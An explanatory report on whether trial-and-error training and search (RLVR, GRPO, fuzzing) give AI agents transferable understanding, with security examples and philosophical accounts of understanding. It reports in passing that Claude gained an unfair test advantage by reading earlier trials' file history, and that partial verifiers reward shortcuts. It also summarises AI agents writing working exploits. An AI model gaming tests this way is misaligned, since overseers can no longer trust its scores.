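# Does blind success-driven search produce transferable understanding in AI agents?

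## The question and the terms it uses

Many AI systems improve by trial and error. A program proposes an answer, an automatic test checks whether it works, and the system keeps the answers that pass. Developers use this loop to train language models on mathematics, programming and games, and also to have a trained model work on a single hard problem. The loop needs a reliable test, but nobody has to explain the subject to the system. It is less clear whether the system comes to understand the subject, roughly as a human expert does, or only collects answers that happen to pass.

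A payroll program pays the wrong amount in some Februaries, and two programmers try to repair it. A set of tests decides whether they have succeeded. One programmer guesses, changing a line, rerunning the tests and undoing the change if they still fail, then trying another line, until everything passes on the sixtieth try. The other is an expert, who reads the code, notices that it has no rule for leap years and writes one. Both programs pass the tests, and the repaired code may even be the same, since a long run of guesses can land on the right line. To tell the programmers apart, one has to ask about something the tests did not cover. The expert can say, without running the repaired program, what it will pay in February 2100, which is not in a leap year, although 2096 and 2104 are leap years. If an invoicing program has a similar gap in its calendar, the expert will already suspect the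 cause, while the guesser will have to search line by line again.

In this report, understanding means mechanistic understanding, which is a model of how a system works that lets its holder predict what a change would do and reuse the parts elsewhere. There are fuller accounts of understanding, but this one lets us test whether an agent understands. Success-driven search means producing attempts and keeping those that pass a test. It is blind to the extent that no model of why earlier attempts failed guides the next one.

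*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) contains a simple machine example of the problem. A language model had to replace each digit of an input according to a fixed rule and join the results. The automatic check covered only the last pair, so a response with only that pair right earned the same reward as one with every replacement right. The reward therefore could not favour the rule over the shortcut. The experimenters could tell the difference because they measured correctness separately with a complete check. Developers who train on a partial check seldom have a complete one, since they would normally train on that instead.

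### Agents and verifiers

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to produce more text. An agent is a language model, or another learned program, that acts in steps, using the result of each step to choose the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent uses tools and pursues goals with little or no human oversight. Ordinary software around the model carries out its requests. For example, when the model requests a file, the software opens it and returns the contents. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this software the harness or scaffold, and points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. An agent's score can therefore rise because the harness improved, even if the model did not change.

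A verifier is an automatic check of whether an attempt succeeded, usually with a pass or fail result. For program code, it is commonly a set of unit tests, which run the code on known cases and compare the results with the correct ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists others: a proof checker for formal logic, a database lookup for factual questions, and the final result for a game. A good verifier checks the state the agent leaves behind rather than what the agent says about it. In Anthropic's example, a travel agent program may say it has booked a flight, but the verifier checks whether a reservation exists in the database.

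Anthropic also advises developers to grade what an agent produced and not the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. This seems right as advice on fair scoring, but it makes understanding harder to assess, because the guesser and the expert differ in the path they take. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* names only one way that training against a verifier can go wrong, in which the model finds solutions that pass but are not really correct. The payroll guesser is a further case, in which the solution is correct but the solver could not say why.

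Much of the evidence on this question comes from computer security, where success is unusually easy to check. A capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, is a security exercise in which the solver must recover a secret string, the flag, from a deliberately weak system. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) note in *Capture the Flags* that a solver typically has to read code, modify it and use tools. The flag is a convenient verifier because comparing two strings takes no judgement, and if the flag is long and random, nobody will guess it by luck. Recovering such a flag is therefore good evidence that the solver found some way to get it, but much weaker evidence of how. An agent might have worked out the flaw, recognised a familiar-looking file or remembered a published solution.

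### Vulnerabilities, exploits and chains

NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *vulnerability* as any weakness in an information system, its procedures or its controls that an attacker could use. This report uses the word more narrowly to mean a flaw in software. An exploit is an input or program that uses the flaw to do something forbidden. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the security researcher Heelan explains that an exploit is supposed to let you do something you should not be able to do, so you check it by running it and seeing whether you can now do that thing.

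Most flaws give an attacker only a little. A primitive is a limited, reusable capability gained from a vulnerability, such as the ability to read memory that the program should protect. An exploit chain combines several primitives or vulnerabilities to achieve a goal that none of them could achieve alone. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which describes the internet infrastructure company's tests of AI models on its own code, observes that real attacks rarely depend on one bug.

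*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) presents a benchmark, or standard set of tasks for comparing systems, based on the difference between these stages. Lee and Brumley object that existing security benchmarks count a crash as success, which gives an agent that can only crash a program the same mark as one that can take control of it. Their benchmark divides the path from reaching the faulty code to full control into 16 capabilities and checks each one automatically. The objection applies well beyond security, because a single pass or fail at the end of a long task hides where a failed attempt stopped and which parts of the work the agent can do reliably.

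Chains matter to the question because they look like composition, which is solving a new task by combining skills learned separately or in other combinations. A finished chain doesn't prove composition, since an agent could in principle find the whole chain by chance, but this quickly becomes less likely as chains get longer. If each link has a one in ten chance of being right and the verifier gives no feedback until all the links are in place, a chain of four takes about ten thousand tries. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) make the same point about long mathematical reasoning in *Do Not Waste Your Rollouts*: when every attempt starts afresh, the chance that one of them contains all the necessary intermediate conclusions can fall exponentially as problems get harder. An agent that builds long chains in few attempts therefore has some guidance, which may come from an understanding of the target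 (the particular program, system or challenge), memory of a similar chain, or informative error messages along the way.

### Counting attempts

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same agent can fail a task on one run and solve it on the next. The usual measure for this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

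pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent that solves a challenge one time in four has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@10 of about 94%. In practice nobody knows p. Evaluators run some larger number of attempts, n, count the c that passed, and ask how often a random draw of k from the n would contain only failures. Subtracting that fraction from one gives the estimate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this estimate is unbiased, whereas putting the observed success rate straight into the simpler formula gives answers that are too low on average. With 50 passes in 200 attempts the two methods give 94.8% and 94.4% for pass@10, a small gap, but a systematic one.

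The choice of k changes what a score means. Anthropic compares pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with a stricter measure, pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. An agent that succeeds three times in four will succeed on three attempts in a row only about 42% of the time. Pass@k is enough for a solver that can easily check its answers and make many attempts, because it needs only one success. An agent that succeeds once in a hundred tries has a pass@500 above 99%. So when reinforcement learning raises a model's first-try success rate from 1% to 90%, the solutions need not be new. The base model, which is the model before that training, could already produce them given enough attempts.

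### Two places where success acts

In training, success changes the model. The standard method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In the procedure *ReSyn* (2026) describes, the model receives a question and writes several candidate solutions, a verifier scores each one 1 (accepted) or 0 (rejected), and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make solutions like the accepted ones more likely. The weights are the numbers that determine what the model produces from a given input. The model uses the changed weights on every later task, whether or not the changes help. If they improve performance on tasks or targets outside the training set, that improvement is called transfer.

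When a model searches for a solution to a single task, its weights usually don't change. The simplest method samples many independent attempts and keeps the best. More elaborate methods store earlier attempts and put the promising ones into the next prompt, so that later attempts can build on them. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) compares a model used this way to a student who keeps getting better notes on an assignment but never takes in the ideas behind it. The stored attempts are discarded when the run ends, and the next run starts from the same weights.

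Later attempts can use what earlier ones found if there is a record of it. Wang and colleagues found that most search methods discard what attempts reveal, even within a run, so models rederive the same conclusions and repeat the same failed approaches. Their method records these conclusions and failures and adds them to the prompt for the next batch of attempts on the same problem. *FINDER* (2026) studies agents that carry written lessons from one task to later ones while the model itself stays frozen. Information can also carry over accidentally. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the file history left by previous trials.

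A change in a model's weights does not by itself imply that anything useful will carry over to other problems. Yuksekgonul and colleagues train a model's weights during the search, on a single problem, in 50 rounds of 512 attempts, using a numerical score rather than a pass-or-fail verdict. They say the model need not generalize, because their goal is one excellent solution to that problem. Written memory is also not always the weaker tool. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) compared plain search, search with an evolving external memory, and search with weight updates, and memory scored highest on all five tasks. However, those scores come from the same problems the systems were searching, so they do not show whether the memory would help with a different one.

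Rich Sutton's essay on the *bitter lesson* of AI research says that search and learning are the two methods that keep improving as computers get faster. Both turn computing power into successes, which is perhaps why people confuse them, and this causes much of the misunderstanding about what AI agents understand. Heelan expects that, given an agent that can search and a verifier that is accurate, fast and needs no human, the output of exploits will depend more and more on how much computation an organisation can buy. This claim is about search on single tasks. If it is right, a model can produce many exploits without changing, so it would be a mistake to treat those exploits as evidence that it learned from finding them. It would also be a mistake to conclude, from watching an agent fail a hundred times on one target, that its training taught it nothing general. Heelan remarks that useful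 search already requires a model that can take in information and decide sensibly where to look next, and that ability has to come from training of some kind.

### What depends on the answer

If an agent's success on one target is weak evidence of success on the next, benchmark scores overstate its ability. A company that sees an agent solve 80% of a public set of challenges would then be wrong to expect a success rate near 80% on its own systems. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Heelan holds that results on capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) and old vulnerabilities are weak evidence of how agents would do against hard targets with unknown flaws.

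If success does carry over, narrow training has broad effects, some of them unintended. A developer who rewards a model only for repairing programs may end up with one that is also better at breaking them. Tests of repair would not reveal this, so scores in the trained field would understate how much the model had changed.

More passes on familiar tasks cannot decide between these two possibilities. The agent has to be tested on targets that differ from those it trained on, and what the results show depends on how the targets differ. Changed targets keep the original flaw but alter its surroundings, as when someone renames everything in the payroll program and rearranges its files. An agent that fails on them was probably relying on surface cues, while one that succeeds has shown only that it was not relying on those particular cues. New targets, such as the invoicing program, test whether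 anything the agent learned still helps when all the details are different. These tests can be undermined by data contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test questions during training, so that a target the experimenter considers new is already familiar to the model. Combinations put together faults or skills that the agent has met only separately, and the experimenter has to know which of them the agent could already handle. In each case the base model should get the same harness and the same number of attempts as the trained one. Otherwise the effect of a larger search at test time can be mistaken for something the model learned in training.

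## How blind the search is and what a pass or fail can teach

How many attempts an agent needs depends on what guides its choice of the next one. A combination lock with three dials of 100 positions each has 1,000,000 combinations, and each try either opens it or doesn't. Trying the combinations in order takes about 500,000 tries on average and a million at worst, while picking at random without remembering failures takes a million on average. Remembering every failure therefore only halves the average number of tries, because each failure rules out one combination and gives no information about the rest.

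Now suppose the lock is faulty, and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct position. The searcher can set the dials one at a time, which takes at most 100 tries per dial and 300 in all. The search is shorter because even a try without a click rules out many combinations. If the first dial doesn't click at 37, the searcher can discard all 10,000 combinations that begin with 37. Each added dial widens the gap between the two locks. A fourth would raise the maximum from 1,000,000 tries to 100,000,000 on the silent lock, and from 300 to 400 on the clicking one. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives the example of a safe with ten dials, where clicks cut the average search from fifty billion billion settings to five hundred.

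The saving depends on being able to keep partial progress, as the searcher does by leaving a correct dial alone. Simon illustrates this with two watchmakers who are often interrupted while assembling watches of a thousand parts each. One loses the whole unfinished watch whenever he puts it down, while the other builds stable units of ten parts and loses only the unit he is working on. With a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, Simon estimates that the first watchmaker takes about four thousand times as long to finish a watch.

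Feedback can make a search far faster without giving the searcher a model of the target. A click from the faulty safe shows where an attempt is wrong but not why, so someone who opens the safe in five hundred tries has learned its combination but not how safes work.

### Blind variation and fuzzing

The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in 1960 that creative thought, like other ways of gaining knowledge, works by blind variation and selective retention. People produce variants without knowing which will succeed, and keep the ones that do. A search can be blind in this sense without being random, as when someone tries a lock's combinations in order.

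More than fifty years of argument followed. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suggests that it lasted so long partly because neither side had properly defined blindness. He describes each idea by its initial probability of occurring to the person, its eventual usefulness, and how much the person knew about that usefulness beforehand. This makes blindness a matter of degree. In the payroll example, both programmers write a useful line of code, but only the expert knew in advance that it would work. A third programmer might try the leap-year repair first out of habit, with little knowledge of whether it would work. That idea would have a high initial probability but still be largely blind. The same could be true when a language model produces the right answer on its first try.

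Coverage-guided fuzzing, a method of software testing, is a very pure case of blind variation with good feedback. A fuzzer tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of altered inputs, and a coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the program's code run on each input. According to AFL++'s *Technical Details*, the documentation of one such tool, an input that triggers new behaviour joins a queue of starting points for later rounds. It does not automatically replace earlier inputs, so the fuzzer can explore several incompatible features of a file format side by side.

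Michal Zalewski's *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014) describes using this method to produce a JPEG image from a text file containing only the word "hello". He gave a fuzzer the file and a program that expects JPEG images. The program rejected the file. It also rejected a version with a different first byte, but it ran slightly different code that time, so the fuzzer kept that version and altered it further. After about six hours on eight processor cores, and hundreds of millions of runs, the fuzzer produced a valid image, which was blank, 3 pixels wide and 784 pixels tall.

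Each new code path signals partial progress. When the tested program makes a large check in one step, the search gets no such signal, and the method fails. Zalewski's example is a comparison with a whole password, which gives a nearly correct guess the same result as a completely wrong one.

The fuzzer started with no information about images and produced JPEGs without forming any model of what the parts of the file were for. A person writing a JPEG byte by byte would have to understand the format. Zalewski reports that the fuzzer will also produce GIFs if run on a GIF library. The procedure is the same, but nothing from the JPEG search helps with the GIFs. A general search method can therefore succeed on many targets without any transfer between them.

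### What a language model brings to the search

Simon thought that selectivity in problem solving comes from feedback on the paths already tried and from experience with similar problems. A fuzzer has only the feedback. A language model also has, in a sense, a great deal of experience from pretraining, its initial training on a very large body of text. It might start on the lock by trying birthdays and anniversaries, because people often choose them. This would save a lot of time if the owner had used such a date, but not if the three numbers were random.

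*Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* quotes Campbell's reply to Simon that this sort of selectivity is "already achieved wisdom of a more general sort", and so cannot explain how anyone reaches a truly new solution. Where the wisdom is wrong, or only partly right, it excludes places where the solution might be. *The Principle of Blind Variation* holds that the knowledge guiding today's trials itself came from earlier trial and error. On this view, pretraining gives a model the results of other people's blind searches. That may well be true, but it is nearly unfalsifiable, since one can always trace guidance back to some earlier search. For transfer, the origin of the knowledge matters less than whether it still works on a new target.

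Campbell's warning about excluded solutions is easier to test. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave language models a limited number of queries to find hidden solutions. One task was to find the highest point of an unseen curve that had many moderate hills and a single tall, narrow peak. With 36 queries, GPT-5 reached 85% of the maximum on average. A rule a few lines long reached 94% by spreading most of its queries across the whole range and then refining the best point. In a second task, some branches of a tree offered good early rewards but little after that. GPT-5 scored 58% on this task, and a simple rule scored 94%. GPT-5 ran without its reasoning mode in both tasks, but smaller models that used one also scored below the simple rules.

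The models tended to settle on an early find and keep searching near it. They did better when the experimenters divided the same number of queries among several independent runs, even though JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that this cannot beat the best possible single run. The models were evidently making poor use of their search history. However, they date from 2025, and the tasks were artificial, so pretraining could offer few hints about where the solution lay. The results give reason to doubt that language models search well when they lack relevant knowledge, but they are not evidence about programming or other fields covered at length in the training data.

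The word "blind" fits today's agents best when it describes how they train. In the experiments in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the agent sees the environment's response to every action it takes, but the reward that changes its weights is a single score at the end, which gives very little guidance about what to learn from the attempt. The search itself has a good deal of guidance, because pretraining makes some attempts far more probable than others and agents can usually read an error message and change course. Agents are blind in Campbell's sense whenever they go beyond what they know, but so are human experts, so this does not distinguish agents from them.

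### How GRPO turns passes and fails into training

Xi and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which is now a standard way of doing RLVR. An older method trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt should go, so that training can favour attempts that do better than expected. GRPO needs no second model because it runs several attempts at the same task and uses their average score as the expected score.

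A round of training begins as RLVR usually does: the current model makes a group of G attempts at one task, and the verifier gives attempt i a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0. The training program then calculates the attempt's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Next, the program adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens (words or pieces of words) in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those in attempts with a negative advantage less probable. The further an advantage is from zero, the stronger the adjustment. To keep the model from changing too fast, the program limits how much an update can gain from changing a token's probability, and it penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy. The adjusted model then makes the next group of attempts.

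Suppose that two of eight attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The two passes together weigh as much as the six failures. If all eight attempts fail, the mean is 0 and no attempt differs from it, so every advantage is 0 and the group contributes nothing to the lesson. (The software adds a tiny number to the denominator, so that it never divides by zero.)

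| Passes in a group of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none passed | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none failed |

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how often groups are silent in this way. If each attempt passes with probability p, all G attempts in a group have the same result with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. When a model solves a task 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight are silent. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, they put the share of silent groups at 44%, counting groups whose attempts all pass or all fail. A model guessing at the silent lock would see a success in about one group out of 125,000.

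In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to train an eight-billion-parameter model on SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. The model almost never succeeded at first, and extensive reinforcement learning barely changed that, so they had to train it on expert demonstrations before reinforcement learning. The same model began near zero on WebShop, a simulated online shop, but 20 training steps raised its success rate to 34.4%. So a model that starts near zero can still learn if some attempts earn a reward. Rewards for partial success may have helped on WebShop, which gives them in Xi and colleagues' version.

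A group in which every attempt fails gives GRPO no training signal, because GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others in its group. Other training rules avoid this problem. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) analyses a rule that gives every pass +1 and every failure −1, regardless of the other attempts. After eight failures, this rule makes the model less likely to repeat any of them, and the paper proves that on average this change raises the chance of at least one pass in a group. However, the rule doesn't steer the model towards any particular alternative. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes another remedy, replacing groups that give no signal with fresh samples. This avoids wasted updates, but it doesn't help with a task the model never solves, because every new group will also contain only failures.

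### Credit for every step

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. This is already crude for a single answer to a mathematics question, and an agent may take dozens of actions before the verifier scores the attempt. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes the usual way of training such agents, which applies one advantage to every thought and action from the first turn to the final answer.

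In a winning attempt, an agent repairing the payroll program might open an irrelevant file, rename a variable for no reason, notice that the leap-year rule is missing, and add it. All four actions would get +1.73. In a losing attempt, it might notice the missing rule at once but make a typing error in the repair. The correct diagnosis and the typing error would both get −0.58.

Training can still work because credit accumulates over many attempts. If the pointless renaming occurs in one of the two winning attempts and three of the six losing ones, its total credit is 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or zero apart from rounding. If the correct diagnosis occurs in both winning attempts and two of the losing ones, its total is about +2.3. (This is a simplification, since all the actions share the same weights.) With so few attempts, chance can easily reverse the order. Renaming would score about +2.9 if it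 occurred in both winners and only one loser. Over thousands of groups, such accidents should mostly cancel out. But the credit for a useless habit that regularly accompanies good work will not cancel, because the habit occurs more often in winning attempts, and the verifier's results contain no information that would separate it from the steps that made those attempts succeed.

Lucky answers get the same treatment as lucky steps. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, note that a model guessing at four-option questions will be right about four times in a group of sixteen. A correct attempt gets an advantage of 3.87 if it is the only one in the group, and 1 if half the group is correct, whether the model reasoned or guessed. Rare successes are the most worth learning from on a hard problem, but they get the most weight even where they are most likely to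 be luck. Wang, Basu and colleagues find that 56% of the problems in a common mathematics training set have answers from a limited range, such as small whole numbers. For over half of those problems, though, a random guess from the range would be right at most 1% of the time, so the 56% figure makes guessing sound more rewarding than it is. They see a similar problem in agents that search for information, where a correct final answer also rewards redundant and invalid searches.

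The proposed remedy gives every correct attempt the same weight, however rare it is. On a small model, it raised the average score over eight mathematics benchmarks from 34.2% to 36.6%, though the score fell on one of the main open-answer tests. The revised rule stops giving rare guesses extra weight, but it still cannot distinguish a guess from a reasoned answer.

To do better, training needs feedback on individual steps, like the clicks of the faulty lock. *DeepSeekMath* already described a version of GRPO in which a second model scores each reasoning step, and a step's advantage is the sum of the scores from that point on. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) starts from successful attempts and estimates how necessary each action was, given the outcome. In *TRCA* (2026), step scores become the main source of learning when every attempt in a group has failed.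 All of these methods add information that the final verdict does not contain, so somebody or something has to supply it. If a scoring model judges the steps, its errors also affect the training.

### Heelan's conditions for automation by search

In January 2026, Heelan set out two conditions for automating any task by search: a capable searcher and a fast, accurate verifier. The searcher also needs a working environment and suitable tools to explore without human help. He regards exploit development as the ideal case.

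Heelan's own experiment used a previously unknown vulnerability in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. He gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 six scenarios with different protections and goals, and checked each result automatically. He ran each agent ten times with a limit of 30 million tokens per run, which costs about $30 with Opus 4.5. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four, mostly in less than an hour. The hardest scenario took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and 50 million tokens. That run cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other runs he had going in parallel.

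No public exploit for this vulnerability existed, so the agents could not recall one. Heelan adds that they reused known gaps in the protections, as human exploit developers normally do, rather than discovering new ones, but combined them in a new way. Reusing known parts in a new place is much of what expertise consists of, so this does not count against the agents. But the success counts do not show how much of the result came from understanding the parts and how much from trying until something passed. Benchmarks that check intermediate stages, such as Lee and Brumley's, can at least show where an attempt stopped. Heelan also cautions that QuickJS has about a tenth of the code of the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox, and is at least ten times less complex.

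The agents could fail offline, on a copy of the program, and keep only what worked. Heelan separates this from tasks in which the agent must search in the real environment and a wrong action can end the search for good. For example, an intruder in a live network may alert the defenders with one mistake, and an engineer who looks after a company's running systems could delete the main database with one bad command. Heelan thinks his experiment is less informative about such tasks, because an agent can't solve them simply by using more tokens to search more widely. He suggests watching whether companies manage to sell agents that do the engineer's job, since models that can do it could probably also handle many of the intruder's tasks.

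An agent that succeeds once in a hundred tries can keep trying offline until it succeeds. If the first mistake is final, the same agent fails 99 times out of 100. Longer tasks make this worse, since an agent that gets each of 20 irreversible steps right 95% of the time finishes only about 36% of its attempts. A verifier that checks the result afterwards can't prevent the mistake, so the agent must predict what an action will do before taking it. Reliable success on such a task is much better evidence of understanding than an exploit found after hundreds of offline tries, provided the system is unfamiliar enough that the agent can't rely on memory of a similar one.

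## What understanding is and how experts show it

The psychologist Kenneth Craik argued in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that the great advantage of thinking is that it lets people predict what an action would do without taking it. An engineer could build bridges haphazardly and see which ones collapse, or work out in advance whether a design will bear a train. To make that prediction, the engineer translates the bridge into numbers or other symbols, reasons from those symbols to new ones, and translates the result back into a claim about the real bridge.

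Craik's hypothesis was that the brain does this with a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its owner's possible actions, which lets people try out alternatives with little effort. Such a model has to work like the thing it represents, but it needn't resemble it. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine made of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it adds together several regular oscillations, and their sum closely follows the rise and fall of the tide at a given place. Craik also warned that every model differs from its original and so must break down somewhere. The tide predictor would not predict a flood caused by a storm. Understanding of this kind therefore holds only within a certain range, and a programmer can understand a payroll program well without knowing how the computer's processor works.

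AI researchers use the related term "world model" loosely, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026). Some mean a program that predicts what will happen next, while others mean a learned simulator or a system that generates observations and actions together. Mechanistic understanding, as defined at the start, is closer to Craik's idea because it requires prediction and reuse but doesn't specify the model's form.

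### Predictions that explain nothing

A person can predict something reliably without understanding it. The philosopher James Woodward, in *Explanation*, discusses the example of a flagpole and its shadow. Anyone who knows that light travels in straight lines and knows the angle of the sun can calculate the shadow's length from the pole's height. They can also calculate the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is as tall as it is. This is a problem for Carl Hempel's influential theory that to explain a fact is to deduce it from a law of nature and the circumstances, because both calculations are deductions of this kind.

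According to Woodward, an explanation shows what depends on what. A pole's height explains the length of its shadow because a taller pole would cast a longer shadow. The shadow's length does not explain the pole's height, since lengthening the shadow by moving the light would not change the pole. Similarly, a man who takes birth control pills and never becomes pregnant fits a law with no exceptions, but the pills do not explain why he is not pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

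We often can't tell from statistics alone what depends on what. A falling barometer precedes a storm because low air pressure causes both. Woodward points out that the statistics could look the same if the barometer caused the low pressure and the low pressure caused the storm. Tracing the physical process isn't enough either. A billiard cue can leave blue chalk on the cue ball, which then leaves some on the eight ball. The chalk is a real trace of the collision, but only the balls' masses and velocities affect where they go.

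Training can reinforce useless habits along with good work, and these habits are like the chalk. But an agent can act, unlike someone who only watches a barometer, and attempts that happen to leave out a habit help to separate it from the cause of success.

### Understanding as an ability

It seems one can also have a correct explanation, believe it and still not understand. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, describes a biology student learning about "effective population", an adjusted population size that makes a simplified model give accurate answers. The student memorizes the formulas and the conditions for using each one, and gets every straightforward problem right. Yet the student applies them "accurately but blindly", without knowing why the model needs a number that differs from the real population size.

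Strevens's other student is learning Newtonian mechanics. When a block slides down a smooth slope, the slope pushes back on it, and beginners find this force puzzling because the slope doesn't seem to be doing anything. With enough drill, a student can draw the force correctly for the standard slope, but students at this stage still tend to leave such forces out of other diagrams or put them in the wrong places. Strevens thinks they lack the ability to recognise instances of the thing the explanation is about. In his view, someone who places the forces correctly even in unfamiliar situations has grasped them, and doesn't also need to explain why solid objects are rigid, which Newton himself couldn't do.

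In *Understanding and Transparency*, Grimm (2015) holds that what people understand are dependencies, which he pictures as a map. If someone in a coffee shop nudges a table with her knee and her cup spills, the map has an arrow from the nudge to the spill, but none from the music, the time of day or the colour of the cup. A person who understands the map can anticipate how changing one item would or would not change the others, which takes more than accepting the map on an expert's authority. Grimm connects this ability with Woodward's idea that people show understanding by answering the question "What if things had been different?"

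Henk de Regt's theory gives more weight to scientists' skills. In *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026) say that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is consistent. Whether a theory is intelligible depends partly on its own qualities and partly on its users' skills. One test is whether users can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without an exact calculation. In astrophysics, for example, a computer simulation based on the right physics may reproduce an observed signal while astrophysicists still have to work out how the model's assumptions led to that result. De Regt and colleagues consider the test sufficient but not necessary for intelligibility, and best suited to mathematical theories. The payroll expert passes a similar test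 by making the prediction for February 2100.

Some philosophers doubt that the abilities involved in understanding are distinctive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Kareem Khalifa calls them "especially unspecial" because scientists exercise them whenever they test one explanation against another. Emily Sullivan argues that ordinary knowledge also requires abilities. The dispute is mostly about whether understanding is a kind of knowledge. It hardly affects how to test for understanding, since a person who knows how an engine works in Khalifa's sense should also be able to say how a change would affect it.

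Philosophers also disagree about whether a model's origin matters to understanding, a dispute that bears more directly on trial and error. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a reader whose dyslexia happens to turn every falsehood in a bad history book into a truth, and holds that this reader can come to understand the history. Grimm disagrees. He thinks nobody comes to understand the world by reading animal entrails, even when the reading happens to be right, so he requires a reliable connection between the model and the world. Training by success is blind in many ways, but if it regularly produced accurate models, it would meet even Grimm's condition. So an agent's origin in trial and error is not by itself a reason to deny that it understands.

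The philosopher Daniel Dennett would agree, since he thought human understanding arose from a process with no understanding in it. His phrase "competence without comprehension" describes creatures and machines that do the right thing without knowing why. *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) compares a termite mound with the similarly shaped Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona. Gaudí had plans and reasons for what he built, but termites have neither. A calculator also adds correctly without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett thought that comprehension consists of further competences and comes in degrees, rather than being a separate ingredient that termites lack. If he was right, the useful question about an agent is which competences it has besides passing the check.

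*Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) similarly proposes a single framework for measuring understanding in people and machine learning models by what they can do.

### Five tests

The accounts disagree about what understanding is, but between them they suggest five things to look for.

1. When only the surface changes, performance stays the same. Someone who knows that chalk doesn't matter will play as well with green chalk as with blue.
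2. When the mechanism changes, behaviour changes to suit it. If the company in the payroll example stops paying by the day and pays a fixed monthly salary, February's length no longer matters, and a programmer who understood the original fault will not add a leap-year rule.
3. The agent can give a correct account of the cause, including what would have happened otherwise.
4. The agent can reuse what it knows in new combinations. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a car mechanic who can make sense of an engine that she has never met before.
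5. The agent needs fewer attempts on a related target. Craik's engineer builds fewer bridges that collapse.

Two awkward cases help test these: a lock-picker who opens locks by feel and has never thought about what is inside them, and a student who has read all about locks and can explain them but has never managed to open one.

| Test | Lock-picker | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Only the surface changes | Opens the lock as before | Sees that the change is irrelevant |
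| The mechanism changes | Feels a difference, and may or may not adapt | Predicts the effect on paper |
| Account of the cause | Has none | Gives a correct one |
| New combinations | Succeeds where the feel is familiar | Describes a solution but can't carry it out |
| Related target | Needs fewer tries than a beginner | Needs as many tries as a beginner |

Philosophers disagree about whether the lock-picker understands locks. Linda Zagzebski connects understanding with being able to explain oneself, whereas Grimm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allows for understanding that a person can't put into words. The entry also raises the possibility that people can directly grasp how things are connected by handling them. On the definition used here, the lock-picker understands locks to the extent that she can predict what a change would do, even if she can express her predictions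 only through her hand movements. The best test would be to give her a lock with an altered mechanism. She has a model of some sort if she adjusts to it straight away, and a habit if she repeats her old movements until one of them happens to work.

A question that the textbook doesn't answer can test whether the student understands locks. If the student answers correctly, they understand locks and only lack dexterity. If they can only repeat the textbook, they are like the biology student with the formulas.

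Language-model agents raise the student's problem, explaining without understanding, far more than the lock-picker's. They have read a vast number of explanations, so they can easily produce a plausible one, and they can give wrong reasoning for a correct verdict. People also misjudge their own understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that they often believe they understand how a helicopter takes off, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they don't. A correct explanation is therefore weak evidence that an agent understands something unless it also leads to correct predictions.

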